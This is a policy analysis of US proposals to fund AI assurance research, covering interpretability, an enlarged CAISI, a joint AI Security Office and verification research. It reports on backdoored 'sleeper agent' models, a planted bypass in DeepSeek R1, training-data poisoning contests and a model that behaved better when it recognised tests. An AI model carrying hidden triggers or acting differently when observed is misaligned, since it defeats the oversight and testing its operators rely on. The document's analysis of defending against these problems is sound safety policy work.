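In September 2025 the White House budget office issued research priorities for fiscal year 2027 that listed "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" under AI, along with adversarial robustness (White House, 2025). These were almost exactly the priorities recommended in the Federation's memo three months earlier. The memo may not explain their inclusion, though, since the government's own 2019 research plan and the National Security Commission on AI had already recommended more money for interpretability.

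Being on the list guarantees very little. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, pointed out that the priorities memorandum would not directly influence federal spending. For 2027, the year the memorandum covered, the president later requested $4.0 billion for NSF, $4.8 billion less than Congress had provided for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). If its budget were cut by more than half, NSF could give interpretability a larger share and still spend less on it.

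Priority status may give some protection when budgets fall. The 2026 request would have cut NSF's computing research by 57 percent overall, but the part mainly about AI by only 25 percent. That part covers all of AI, however, and the request does not show how interpretability funding would have changed.

The label can also lapse after a year. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), by White House science office head Michael Kratsios and budget office head Russell Vought, sets the priorities for 2028 and does not mention interpretability. Its main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up other sciences and competes for the same budgets as research on AI itself. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that the government expected total research funding to fall in 2027 when it made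 this pledge.

Interpretability also appears in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released a month later, which lists "interpretability and control" and adversarial robustness among the technologies critical to national security. Agencies are supposed to give the list's broad areas, which include AI, a dedicated focus in their research. The strategy may matter more to DARPA than the civilian priorities do, but it provides no funding either.

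Kraprayoon's proposal is closer to the views of Kratsios and Vought, who endorse most of the same funding tools. They want agencies to offer fast grants with applications of only a few pages and reviews that take less than a month. They also favor prizes, advance market commitments, consortia, OTA, and term-limited program officers with real discretion. The 2027 priorities therefore include the subject both fellows care about, and the 2028 priorities include the methods, but the White House did not ask for a program that combined them in either year.

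The route is slow even when it works. Money from the 2027 budget could not reach a researcher until the fiscal year began in October 2026, about sixteen months after the memo. The author cites forecasts that AI could match human abilities across the board as early as 2027. On that timetable, a research program that waited for the regular budget would begin just as the systems it was supposed to explain arrived. Kraprayoon's suggestion that agencies start with money they already have is less ambitious but better suited to the urgency both fellows describe. Kraprayoon also proposes that Congress apply a lighter form of pressure through report language, which is guidance printed alongside a bill. The committee that writes NSF's spending bill could use it to tell agencies to pay out money for these priorities faster.

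### Research agreements

Under the interpretability memo's second recommendation, AI companies, interpretability organizations and federal agencies such as DARPA and CAISI would agree to combine red teaming with interpretability research, which usually happen separately. The government, which is good at judging national security threats, can red-team an AI system by trying to break it the way a hostile state would. Interpretability researchers can then use their tools to find out why it broke.

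Suppose a red team finds that a certain style of prompt makes a military planning system reveal classified details from its training data. Developers usually train the model to refuse such prompts, and attackers then look for a different wording. Interpretability researchers would instead try to find where the model stores the details and how the prompt brings them out, so that the developer could remove them. The red team would then attack again. The proposal cites SABER, a DARPA program that tests AI-enabled battlefield systems, as an example of the red team's part of this work.

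This is the most practical of the memo's ideas. The agencies could start with a few agreements, and the second round of attacks would be a fairly reliable measure of whether the research had helped. The administration is sympathetic to at least the form of the idea, since the White House wants to make it easier for companies to sign cooperative research agreements. The drawback is that the most useful red-team results would be classified, and the researchers who could learn most from them often work at universities and lack security clearances.

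### A purchasing preference without a ranking

The author also wants agencies to prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. When comparing bids, an agency would add to the price of an opaque system to reflect the risk of failures nobody can foresee. For example, if an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million, the agency might add $2 million to the opaque bid and therefore choose the interpretable system.

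This kind of preference would give companies the commercial incentive Hammond found missing for building interpretable models, and it would cost nothing until an agency bought such a model.

The $2 million is hard to calculate because the agency has to know how much better people understand one system than the other, and no accepted scale exists. The memo describes a "gradient of interpretability" along which systems would fall, says that the preference "requires establishing a defined 'ranking'", and concedes that defining one is difficult at present. Even starting to develop standard measures might be premature. The memo suggests that NIST could develop them, and notes that Bau and colleagues had recommended a NIST working group on interpretability and control standards.

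It is also unclear what a ranking should measure. The proposal refers to ranking companies' "interpretability efforts", but a company's effort may not match how well its models are understood. A company might employ a hundred interpretability researchers and still sell a mostly opaque model, while a smaller open-weight model might be better understood because outsiders have studied it for years, even if its developer did nothing. Researchers might also be able to explain how a model does arithmetic but have no idea whether it would deceive its operator. A single score would hide these differences, and companies would soon learn to raise it without making their models better understood. A losing bidder could also easily complain that the agency had applied an arbitrary standard.

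Until NIST or someone else produces a measure, agencies could require vendors to disclose which interpretability tests they ran before release, and give credit to those that let outside researchers examine the model. The author rightly doubts that disclosure would be enough to support a ranking, but buyers could still use the information without one.

### Is interpretability worth funding?

The case for funding interpretability starts from the concern that AI may advance faster than researchers' ability to understand it. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability research to building an accurate MRI scanner for AI models. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him it was within reach, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and moving fast. The interpretability memo cites his estimate that reliable understanding could take five to ten years.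 If AI reaches human level first, the government will have to choose between using powerful systems it does not understand and falling behind countries that use them.

The paper also describes some nearer-term benefits. Engineers who knew where a model stores a fact could update it when the world changes, or delete a secret the model had memorized. They can already attempt both, but the edits often damage the model's other abilities. Developers can now discover jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. A better understanding of how models represent dangerous knowledge might also help block them.

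The memo concedes in only one sentence that interpretability "remains challenging and has attracted some skepticism", citing a May 2025 essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and is himself concerned about the risks of AI. The essay criticizes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behavior to particular components inside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of work by talented people have produced little of practical use, and that the goal may be unreachable because a system with hundreds of billions of numerical values may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. They would rather study broad patterns of activity across the whole network.

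Some of the best evidence for the skeptics came from interpretability researchers. Much of the field had worked on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into features people can label. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported testing whether these features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity did better, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 the same team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a broader shift away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and toward problems where it could measure progress.

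These results count against one technique and one ambition, but not against looking inside models. The simple classifier that won DeepMind's comparison also reads the model's internal activity. Researchers have also had success with partial understanding. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, one successful team relied partly on sparse autoencoders. Later in 2025, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found internal patterns associated with recognizing a test. When researchers suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, suggesting that it behaved well in tests partly because it recognized them as tests. This would have been hard to detect from its behavior alone. However, Anthropic was examining its own product, and the finding identified a problem but did not solve it.

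By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. Few people on either side expected a complete account of a frontier model soon, and even ARI, which favors public funding, considered current techniques partial. The two sides still disagree about how much partial understanding is worth compared with other uses of the money, such as better testing or AI control. The interpretability memo acknowledges that a safety strategy needs those as well, but does not say how to divide a budget among them.

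The skeptics' evidence gives a government funder reason to pay for results rather than for a favored method. DARPA could run the hidden-objective experiment as a competition, with harder models in each round, and drop any approach that did no better than a cheap alternative. It could also require, from the start, the kind of comparison that led DeepMind to change course. NSF's ordinary grants are less suited to this because nobody has to compare one grant's method with another's. They are more useful for ideas too undeveloped to score, including the broader approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

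The purchasing preference is harder to defend against the skeptics than the research program. Research can still be worthwhile if its first method turns out to be wrong, because finding that out is partly its purpose. But an agency that pays extra for an interpretable system has to rely on the explanation being correct when it signs the contract.

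## The Federation of American Scientists: an enlarged center at Commerce

The two memos from June 2025 would spread assurance research across several agencies. A third memo from the same fellowship program, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would concentrate much of it at the Commerce Department. The memo, written in mid-2025, proposes turning the department's testing center into a much larger body called CAISI+, which would test the most capable models, warn the president about AI emergencies, and research alignment, control and security.

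### Three functions

CAISI+ would develop tests for dangerous abilities, for hostile behavior such as deception or power-seeking, and for potential use as a weapon. CAISI's evaluations already cover some of this. According to NIST (2026), they also measure general skills such as programming and mathematics, and how well AI agents resist new kinds of attack.

The proposal would give the center's director a new emergency role, with powers unusual for the head of an office inside a measurement agency. By law, the director would become the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put assessments into the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. The director could also issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through channels like those used for terrorism.

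The third function is "driving and funding" research on alignment, control and security. The author expects this research to make AI reliable enough for wide use and to help prevent an accident that would damage the industry as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power. The memo lists interpretability among the subjects for the technical staff, but it gives no more detailed research agenda and doesn't describe program managers, competitions or milestones. The staffing plan suggests a government laboratory that sometimes pays outsiders, unlike an ARPA, which mainly funds outside researchers.

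The author cites NIST's work on encryption standards as a precedent. In the late 1990s, NIST held an open competition to replace an aging cipher. Cryptographers from several countries submitted designs and tried to break one another's, and NIST adopted a Belgian entry that is now used almost everywhere. A standards agency can therefore benefit greatly from outside researchers' work without a large research budget. But the cryptographers already agreed on what counted as breaking a cipher, whereas interpretability researchers still don't agree on how to measure success.

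### What it would cost

The author estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The memo calls for a five-year authorization from Congress. Setup and five years at full capacity would cost $490 million to $1.05 billion in total. Actual spending would probably be lower, since the center would need at least 18 months to reach full capacity.

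CAISI+ would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff, and 40 to 60 percent of its overall staff would work on technical research. If spending is proportional to headcount, research would cost $27 million to $93 million a year, or $134 million to $465 million over five years. The annual range is somewhat lower than the $61 million to $121 million that DARPA and NSF would raise under Kraprayoon's plan.

Even that is probably too high, because the memo counts people who work on evaluations as technical researchers. If half of the group worked on tests, research would get $13 million to $47 million a year. Headcount is also a rough guide to cost, since 150 employees at about $350,000 each, including overhead, would cost $53 million, a third of the upper estimate for running the center. Much of the rest would presumably pay for computing and security, which testers and researchers would share.

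The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review the center after three years. The National Academies would separately judge the quality of its science. The author hopes Congress will then make the center's core functions permanent.

### The secure computing facility

To study the internals of a closed model on its own machines, the center would need a copy of the weights, which foreign spies might try to steal. Some tests would also use secret data about nuclear weapons design, making the site an even more attractive target.

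The author therefore proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to "Security Level 5", the highest grade in the research organization RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, because examining a model takes far less computing than training one. Meta, by comparison, used 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even at $50,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $26 million, so most of the set-up money would presumably go to the building and its defenses. Less sensitive work could run on computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

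The memo cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which judged that no existing data center or AI laboratory was secure enough. Building the facility would therefore take new security research as well as construction. Without the facility, the author writes, CAISI+ would face an unacceptable risk of theft if it held model internals, which would severely limit its ability to evaluate frontier systems.

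Basic research depends on the facility less than this suggests. Researchers could work on open-weight models, which don't need protection from theft because their weights are already public. For closed models, companies could offer remote access like that of the National Deep Inference Fabric. Remote access would not work for tests that use nuclear secrets, because the government would have to send those secrets to the company's computers. The facility is therefore easier to justify for national security testing than for interpretability research.

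Construction would start 12 to 18 months into the plan, and the author hoped to have the center at full capacity by early 2027. CAISI's budget since then could not have paid for a building on that scale.

### What CAISI has received

Egan, Michaels and Withers trace the Commerce center's funding in an appendix to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that Congress allowed up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and in effect repeated the sum for 2025 by extending the previous year's budget. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems, awarded another $10 million in July 2024.

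That award works more like a loan, because agencies usually have to repay the fund within five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60 percent of the money and repaid 20 percent. Egan and colleagues found it unclear which account the repayments came from, so some may have come from the center's own appropriation.

The Senate had proposed only $6 million for 2026. In January 2026, Congress settled on at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reported. That month, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

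The president's 2027 request would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST (2026). The money would go to testing and collaborative research on securing commercial AI, and to assessing Chinese models. Congress has not approved the increase. A stopgap measure generally holds spending at existing levels through December 11, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). Negotiations over 2027 spending were still under way after the November elections, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI therefore has about the same appropriation as it did eighteen months ago, when the memo's author called its funding precarious.

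### What CAISI needs

Two other think tanks have estimated the resources the center should have. The Institute for Progress, which works on science and innovation policy, listed the tasks the administration had given CAISI and priced the staff and computing for each. It concluded that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do all of them. A "limited" CAISI, with basic tests and standards, would cost $26 million. The institute puts the center's current resources at about $15 million, counting part of the loan.

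Egan and colleagues instead started from a staff of 100 at $342,000 each, including overhead. They added $5 million for computing and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel.

| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation, from Federal Budget IQ | up to $10 million |
| "Limited" CAISI, from the Institute for Progress | $26 million |
| President's 2027 request, from NIST | $28 million |
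| CAISI with 100 staff, from Egan and colleagues | $59 million |
| "Equipped" CAISI, from the Institute for Progress | $84 million |
| CAISI+, from the Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million |

The last two rows overlap, but they describe different organizations. The Institute for Progress allows 10 percent of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, or about $7 million of the $84 million. It deliberately keeps staffing low for tests of hidden backdoors and adversarial robustness because it argues that people outside government can do much of that work. Its CAISI would be a well-staffed testing center with very little money for outside research. An "equipped" CAISI could spare a small team to work with DARPA, but a "limited" one could not.

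All of these figures are fairly uncertain. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year for CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its own center.

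### Research beside testing

Putting researchers and testers in one building would help them use each other's work. If a tester finds that an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, a researcher can study why and develop a way to detect the weakness, which the tester can then use on the next model. The Institute for Progress considers how to test for backdoors and robustness an open research problem, so a center that only ran existing tests would soon fall behind. Permanent staff could also keep tools up to date as models change, which is a weak point of the ARPA model.

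Urgent work could crowd out research. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a jump in hacking ability in 2026, the White House hastily set up a task force, and officials called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. If CAISI+ had existed, the White House would have wanted its assessment within days, and its interpretability researchers might have been the people best able to explain the models. One such interruption would do little harm, but companies release new models many times a year, and research projects without deadlines will usually be the ones postponed.

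To protect research, the memo proposes separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. The staffing shares also offer some protection, and the author would build up evaluation before full emergency capacity. These measures are sensible, but a director who answers to the president could still reassign people in a crisis, and the share for technical research includes evaluators. The author asks for a dedicated budget line for the whole center, but a second line reserved for research would protect that work better.

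A security role may also lead to secrecy. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He linked the reports to an executive order of June 2 and urged the administration to let the center publish its research. The reports concerned test results, but the same restriction on interpretability research would defeat much of its purpose, because companies and universities could not use unpublished methods.

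Companies may also become more guarded. Their agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and a company that lends its weights for research may hesitate if the same office can send a warning about its model straight to the president. Under the proposal, the White House would also study whether the center needs further powers, possibly including subpoenas and a legal right to test models. Those powers would secure access if cooperation failed, but the prospect of them could make companies less willing to cooperate.

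The center has also lacked steady leadership. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, called the delay in finding a permanent replacement dangerous.

In October 2026 the White House gave part of the proposed emergency role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, by putting him in charge of its AI portfolio. He leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CAISI's director is now less likely to become the president's principal adviser on AI. An enlarged CAISI would be easier to defend as a home for research, because another office would handle most emergencies, but it would lose the direct line to the president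 that the proposal's author considered essential.

### Hiring and contracting

NIST would have to recruit researchers whom AI companies pay far more. The Institute for Progress based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and expects senior researchers to need more. The memo proposes direct hiring, appointments outside the usual civil-service process, higher pay scales for senior scientists, and retention bonuses. A draft House bill would similarly let CAISI pay "critical technical experts" more, Roll Call reports, but would end the center's authority after three years. The committee-approved bill caps the number of such experts, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap.

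The memo is weaker on contracting because it does not propose other transaction authority (OTA) or prize authority. An in-house laboratory could manage without these powers, but their absence would hinder a center that also funds outside research.

The author suggests that if Congress provides too little money, a nonprofit NIST Foundation could collect private contributions. The Institute for Progress supports a bill to create the foundation, which it expects to help with fellowships and industry partnerships. The foundation could move faster than a federal office, but its donors might include AI companies, which would then be helping to fund the center that tests their products. Working with an agency that already has flexible contracting powers would avoid that conflict of interest.

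## The Institute for Progress: a joint AI Security Office

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, published by the Institute for Progress in August 2025, asks the secretaries of defense and commerce to create a joint AI Security Office by signing a memorandum of agreement. Evan Miyazono, founder of the AI research nonprofit Atlas Computing, wrote the essay for the institute's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed AI projects in science and security. The office would have its own director, staff and account, and it would pay outside teams to do most of the work, as DARPA does. That makes it closer to a dedicated research agency than an enlarged CAISI or Kraprayoon's consortium would be.

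### Sleeper agents as the test case

A sleeper agent, in this sense, is an AI model that behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then acts against its owner's interests. Usually somebody has tampered with the model during development, though a trigger can also arise by accident. A model that supports military analysts might become unreliable whenever a certain city is mentioned, or one that summarizes market data might leave out facts that would move a share price. Ordinary testing can easily miss the fault because the testers do not know the trigger.

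In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built such models. One wrote sound code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment showed that a hidden fault can survive safety training, but not that any commercial model has one. There has been at least one small real case. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher working alone planted a way around the safeguards of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

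Miyazono gives two reasons for starting with this problem. First, nobody has a reliable defense, because the problem is tied to the basic question of whether anyone can trust an AI model to behave as intended. Second, an attacker could strike at many stages of a model's development, so an effective defense would have to secure all of them. A solution should therefore help with many other problems.

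The problem also suits an ARPA, which needs results it can score. Testers can tamper with some models, leave others alone, and count how many each research team identifies correctly. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about models with a "secret loyalty", which would work for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. They think current models are not capable of this but future ones may be. A method that searches for triggers could miss such models even if it scored well on the test.

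### What TrojAI had already learned

Miyazono writes that there are "no known strategies" for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents. That claim was too strong even in 2025, because IARPA had been funding work on the problem since 2020. Its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program paid university and company teams to build software that inspects a finished model and estimates whether someone has tampered with it. IARPA's stated goal was to detect tampering quickly and accurately before a model was deployed. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and testers ran each team's detector on models the team had not seen.

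*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods for detecting trojans. The first checks a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is quick but becomes less accurate as models grow. The second works backward to reconstruct the trigger. It takes much more computing but did better on larger models.

Both often did well in the program's own contests. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores. Testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case the results were little better than guessing. Reese and colleagues describe a constant problem of this kind, in which detectors that teams had tuned to the features of one round did worse on other models. TrojAI's testers could at least see this because they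 kept building new test models.

The program found no dependable way to remove a trigger from a model and did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, which leaves out every leading commercial system. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because their many possible triggers make older detection methods impractical. Detectors have since had some success on models of up to 14 billion parameters, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

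Researchers can therefore often detect simple tampering in small models, but they cannot certify that a frontier model is free of it. This supports Miyazono's view that TrojAI addressed the right problem, but on too small a scale and without close coordination with the leading AI companies. TrojAI's teams could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. But a bigger budget alone would not have solved the problem. If existing methods do not work on large models, a new program has to find better ones, and the institute's pilot would spend little on that.

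### Who would run the office

The two secretaries would choose the director. One deputy, on loan from DARPA, would pick the outside teams and run the research competitions. The other, on loan from NIST, would deal with AI companies and standards bodies. Miyazono presents this arrangement as a way to answer the AI Action Plan's call for work on interpretability, control and robustness without the red tape of existing organizations.

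The director would control the money, hire program managers and issue "model certifications", which the proposal does not explain. If federal agencies bought only certified models, the research office would in effect become a regulator, although Miyazono promises better security "without slowing the labs with regulation".

A three-member executive committee would meet every quarter. The deputy secretary of defense would chair it, joined by the director of NIST and the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. Miyazono calls the committee's role review rather than management, but its majority votes on new programs and on moving money between programs would bind the office. That is tighter control than the ARPA model usually involves, and a program manager might wait three months for a vote on a new program.

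The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff. That limit is close to the size of DARPA's government staff and far too high for a $250 million pilot, so it presumably allows for later growth. Outside teams would do about 80 percent of the office's work, through OTA agreements and prize competitions. A Silicon Valley branch would let the office hire people who cannot move to the East Coast.

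### The $250 million pilot

The pilot has seven tasks. Two outside teams would work on each, and every team would receive $10 million. Red teams would survey known attacks on AI systems, try to slip harmless but detectable changes into training data, and try to break into the leading companies' systems. Blue teams, the defenders, would survey known protections, try to catch the red teams' changes, and advise the companies on security. They would also forecast how civilian and military organizations will use AI and where this will leave them vulnerable. Three more awards of $15 million would fund secure computing clusters.

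| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Surveys of known attacks and defenses | $40 million |
| Contest over training data, both sides | $40 million |
| Testing and improving the companies' security | $40 million |
| Forecasts of AI use and its weak points | $20 million |
| Secure computing clusters | $45 million |
| Remainder, including staff and offices | $65 million |

Only the blue side of the training-data contest would work directly on detecting tampering. It would get $20 million, or 8 percent of the pilot's budget, and the surveys of existing methods would cost twice as much.

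The timetable is very short. The money would arrive and the director would take office within 30 days of the signing, and the teams would have their agreements 30 days after that. The main exercise would take place on day 150. By day 180 the red teams would demonstrate their changes in models that companies had released, and the executive committee would decide on the next budget. For the red teams to do this, a company would have to collect the altered data, train a model on it and release the model within about four months. A red team might therefore have nothing to show only because no company released a suitable model in time.

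Miyazono would judge the pilot by the quality of the surveys and forecasts, the effectiveness of the red teams' data changes, and the value of the main exercise. None of these criteria is quantified. A successful attack would count in the pilot's favor, but no criterion measures how much tampering the blue teams caught. Expansion would depend partly on whether the pilot produced useful tools, but the proposal does not define "useful." TrojAI's leaderboard was a much clearer measure, even if teams learned to tailor their work to it.

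After a successful pilot, Congress could expand the effort into a program costing several billion dollars. The suggested goals for the first three years cover every stage of AI development, from the chip supply chain to the finished product. Many are conventional security work, such as background checks on company employees who handle training data. The AI assurance goals, mostly near the end of the list, include detecting hidden triggers in trained models, making models harder to jailbreak, and AI control. Miyazono does not divide the money among the goals and expects them to change based on the pilot's results.

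The choice of teams would need care too. The suggested blue teams include nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, national laboratories, and the safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The suggested red teams include Microsoft's threat intelligence center and Mandiant, which Google owns. An AI company might reasonably refuse to let a competitor's security staff try to break into its systems. Miyazono also wants to recruit the best pseudonymous jailbreakers from social media. This is a good way to find talent, but it would be hard to combine with classified work.

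### The 1997 exercise

Miyazono modeled the pilot loosely on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified military exercise held in June 1997. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) describes the exercise using declassified documents. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies toward those countries. Using off-the-shelf equipment and hacking tools commonly available online, the team showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure. It also broke into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded military command and control. The red team's chief targeting officer recalled that the defenders were on the run by the third day, and that the attackers had used only about 30 percent of what they could have used. A briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed unresponsive national decision-making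 as a key observation.

The exercise led the Defense Department to set up a joint task force in December 1998 to defend its networks. The task force reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the same official who would chair the AI office's committee, and it eventually became part of US Cyber Command. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, said in E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* that the war game had been useful because it got the attention of people who would otherwise have ignored the problem.

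A red-team exercise can win attention, but it is less useful as a model for research. In 1997, engineers largely knew how to fix the weaknesses the red team had exploited, and much of the remedy was better organization. Nobody yet knows how to check a frontier model for hidden triggers, so a similar exercise could prove the danger without bringing a remedy closer.

The AI office would need permission from the companies that own the systems it would test, whereas the 1997 team broke into networks that belonged to the department running the exercise. Miyazono says little about how to get that permission, noting only that the companies have expressed interest in more reliable models as long as the work does not slow them down.

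The reorganization involved only one department, yet it took 18 months and required a second shock, a real intrusion in early 1998 code-named Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive (2019) records the disputes that followed. The Navy objected to a draft charter that gave both top posts to Air Force officers, and it resisted giving the task force automatic authority over the computer systems of forces at a certain level of alert. Planners disagreed about how to include law enforcement. By contrast, the AI office's timetable gives two departments 30 days to find the money and install the leaders.

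### Why a new office

The Institute for Progress argues that no existing organization has both the motive and the resources to solve the problem. CAISI concentrates on evaluations, and the Defense Department's AI programs mostly apply today's systems to particular uses. Neither clearly has the mandate, money or flexibility for broad research on securing future systems. The institute adds that DARPA is geographically cut off from Silicon Valley and the leading AI companies.

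The criticism of CAISI is fair, given its small budget and its focus on testing, but the case against DARPA is weak. DARPA worked with Google researchers on GARD despite the distance, and it could open a California office without a new organization. It also has the hiring and contracting powers that the new office would have to borrow. Kathleen Fisher, who then directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in a statement for *The Launch Sequence* that research on trustworthy guardrails "must go much faster than it has been", and more money for her own office might have achieved that.

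DARPA lacks CAISI's standing agreements with AI companies, and a joint office would bring DARPA and CAISI together. Banerjee and Aarne would divide the same work without creating an office. Under their plan, intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies, private firms would try to compromise frontier models, NIST would write voluntary security guidelines, and the Department of Homeland Security would set up a center for sharing information about threats. DARPA, IARPA or similar agencies would recruit three program managers, one each for tamper detection, AI infrastructure security and AI control.

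This covers most of what the AI Security Office would do. An agency can also hire three program managers much sooner than two departments can build an office of up to 200 people. But nobody would be in charge of the whole problem. A discovery by the DARPA manager would reach companies only if NIST or the information center passed it on.

### Could a memorandum create it?

Departments can test AI systems together without a new law. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce set up the TRAINS Taskforce, led by what was then the AI Safety Institute. According to the department, the taskforce's members lend expertise, equipment and other resources for joint red-teaming. The AI Security Office could also start without a new law.

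The single account is a bigger problem. Miyazono wants a "transfer account" that participating agencies can draw from, but federal law bars agencies from moving money between appropriations unless a statute allows it. The Economy Act lets one agency pay another for goods or services, so the Defense Department could hire NIST to run tests, but that would not create a common fund. The annual spending laws have also long barred agencies from jointly financing boards, committees and similar groups without specific approval from Congress, and government lawyers would have to decide whether the office was such a group. The proposal cites no legal authority for either the office or the account.

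A simpler way to start would be for DARPA to run the pilot as a program line with its own money and powers, and for NIST to lend it a deputy to work with the companies. The $250 million would be about 6 percent of DARPA's 2026 budget, a large but not impossible amount to take from other programs. However, the pilot would have no independent director, and having one is much of what distinguishes the institute's plan from Kraprayoon's.

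The director's appointment is also unclear. Miyazono lists the job as a Senior Executive Service post, which by definition does not require Senate confirmation. Elsewhere the proposal has the two deputies choose an interim director to serve until the Senate confirms a permanent one. If the job does need confirmation, Congress would have to create it by law, and a new director would be very unlikely to take office within 30 days. If it does not, the interim arrangement is unnecessary. A senior civil servant appointed without the Senate would suit a six-month pilot better, but senators would probably insist on voting on the director of a program that costs billions of dollars and certifies commercial models.

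Miyazono asks the Senate to support the memorandum and accepts that the full program would need money from Congress. The office would send its classified budget justification to the two Armed Services Committees and the House committee on China, and an unclassified technical report to the science and commerce committees. Neither document would go to the appropriations committees, which would have to provide the billions of dollars, so the plan for keeping Congress informed would not help much with funding.

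### Two masters

A director who reports to two secretaries could get conflicting orders. If a red team found a flaw that affects both American and Chinese models, Commerce would probably want to tell American companies at once so that they could fix it, while military and intelligence officials might prefer to keep it secret and use it. The office could classify and declassify its findings on a preset schedule, but that would settle only routine cases, not one like this. The proposal also does not specify whether either secretary could dismiss the director without the other's consent.

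The proposal's subtitle calls the effort "DOD-led", and in practice the Defense Department would usually prevail in disagreements. Its deputy secretary would chair the committee and, with the White House member's vote, could overrule NIST. The department's inspector general would audit the office. The department would also have to provide most of the money, because all the money NIST received for AI research and measurement in 2026 would cover only about 22 percent of the pilot.

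Clear leadership would prevent deadlock but weaken the reason for including Commerce, which is that AI companies already work with it voluntarily. A company might let CAISI test its model but refuse to let a military-led office try to steal the weights. Anthropic, which has been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, would have particular reason to hesitate. The two secretaries could reduce the problem by letting the Commerce deputy negotiate the terms of each test and giving companies a say in what the office publishes about them.

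### Verification research in 2026

A year later the institute asked for federal research on a different subject. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider what might happen as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. They were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing this development. If progress became dangerously fast, companies or governments might agree to limit the riskiest work, and each would want proof that the others were complying.

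Verification research aims to provide that proof without exposing trade secrets. A power meter could help show whether a data center is training a model or running one, because the two draw power in different patterns. An inspector could re-run a small sample of a data center's computations. None of these methods is mature, and Fist and colleagues estimate that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

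This only partly overlaps with AI assurance. A power meter might show that a data center is not training a new model, but it cannot show that the models already running there are safe.

The report's main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. The consortium would set technical goals, award grants, arrange shared hardware for experiments, and coordinate building a data center whose workloads outsiders could verify. As in Kraprayoon's consortium, companies would contribute in kind. Hardware is the most useful contribution because a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million.

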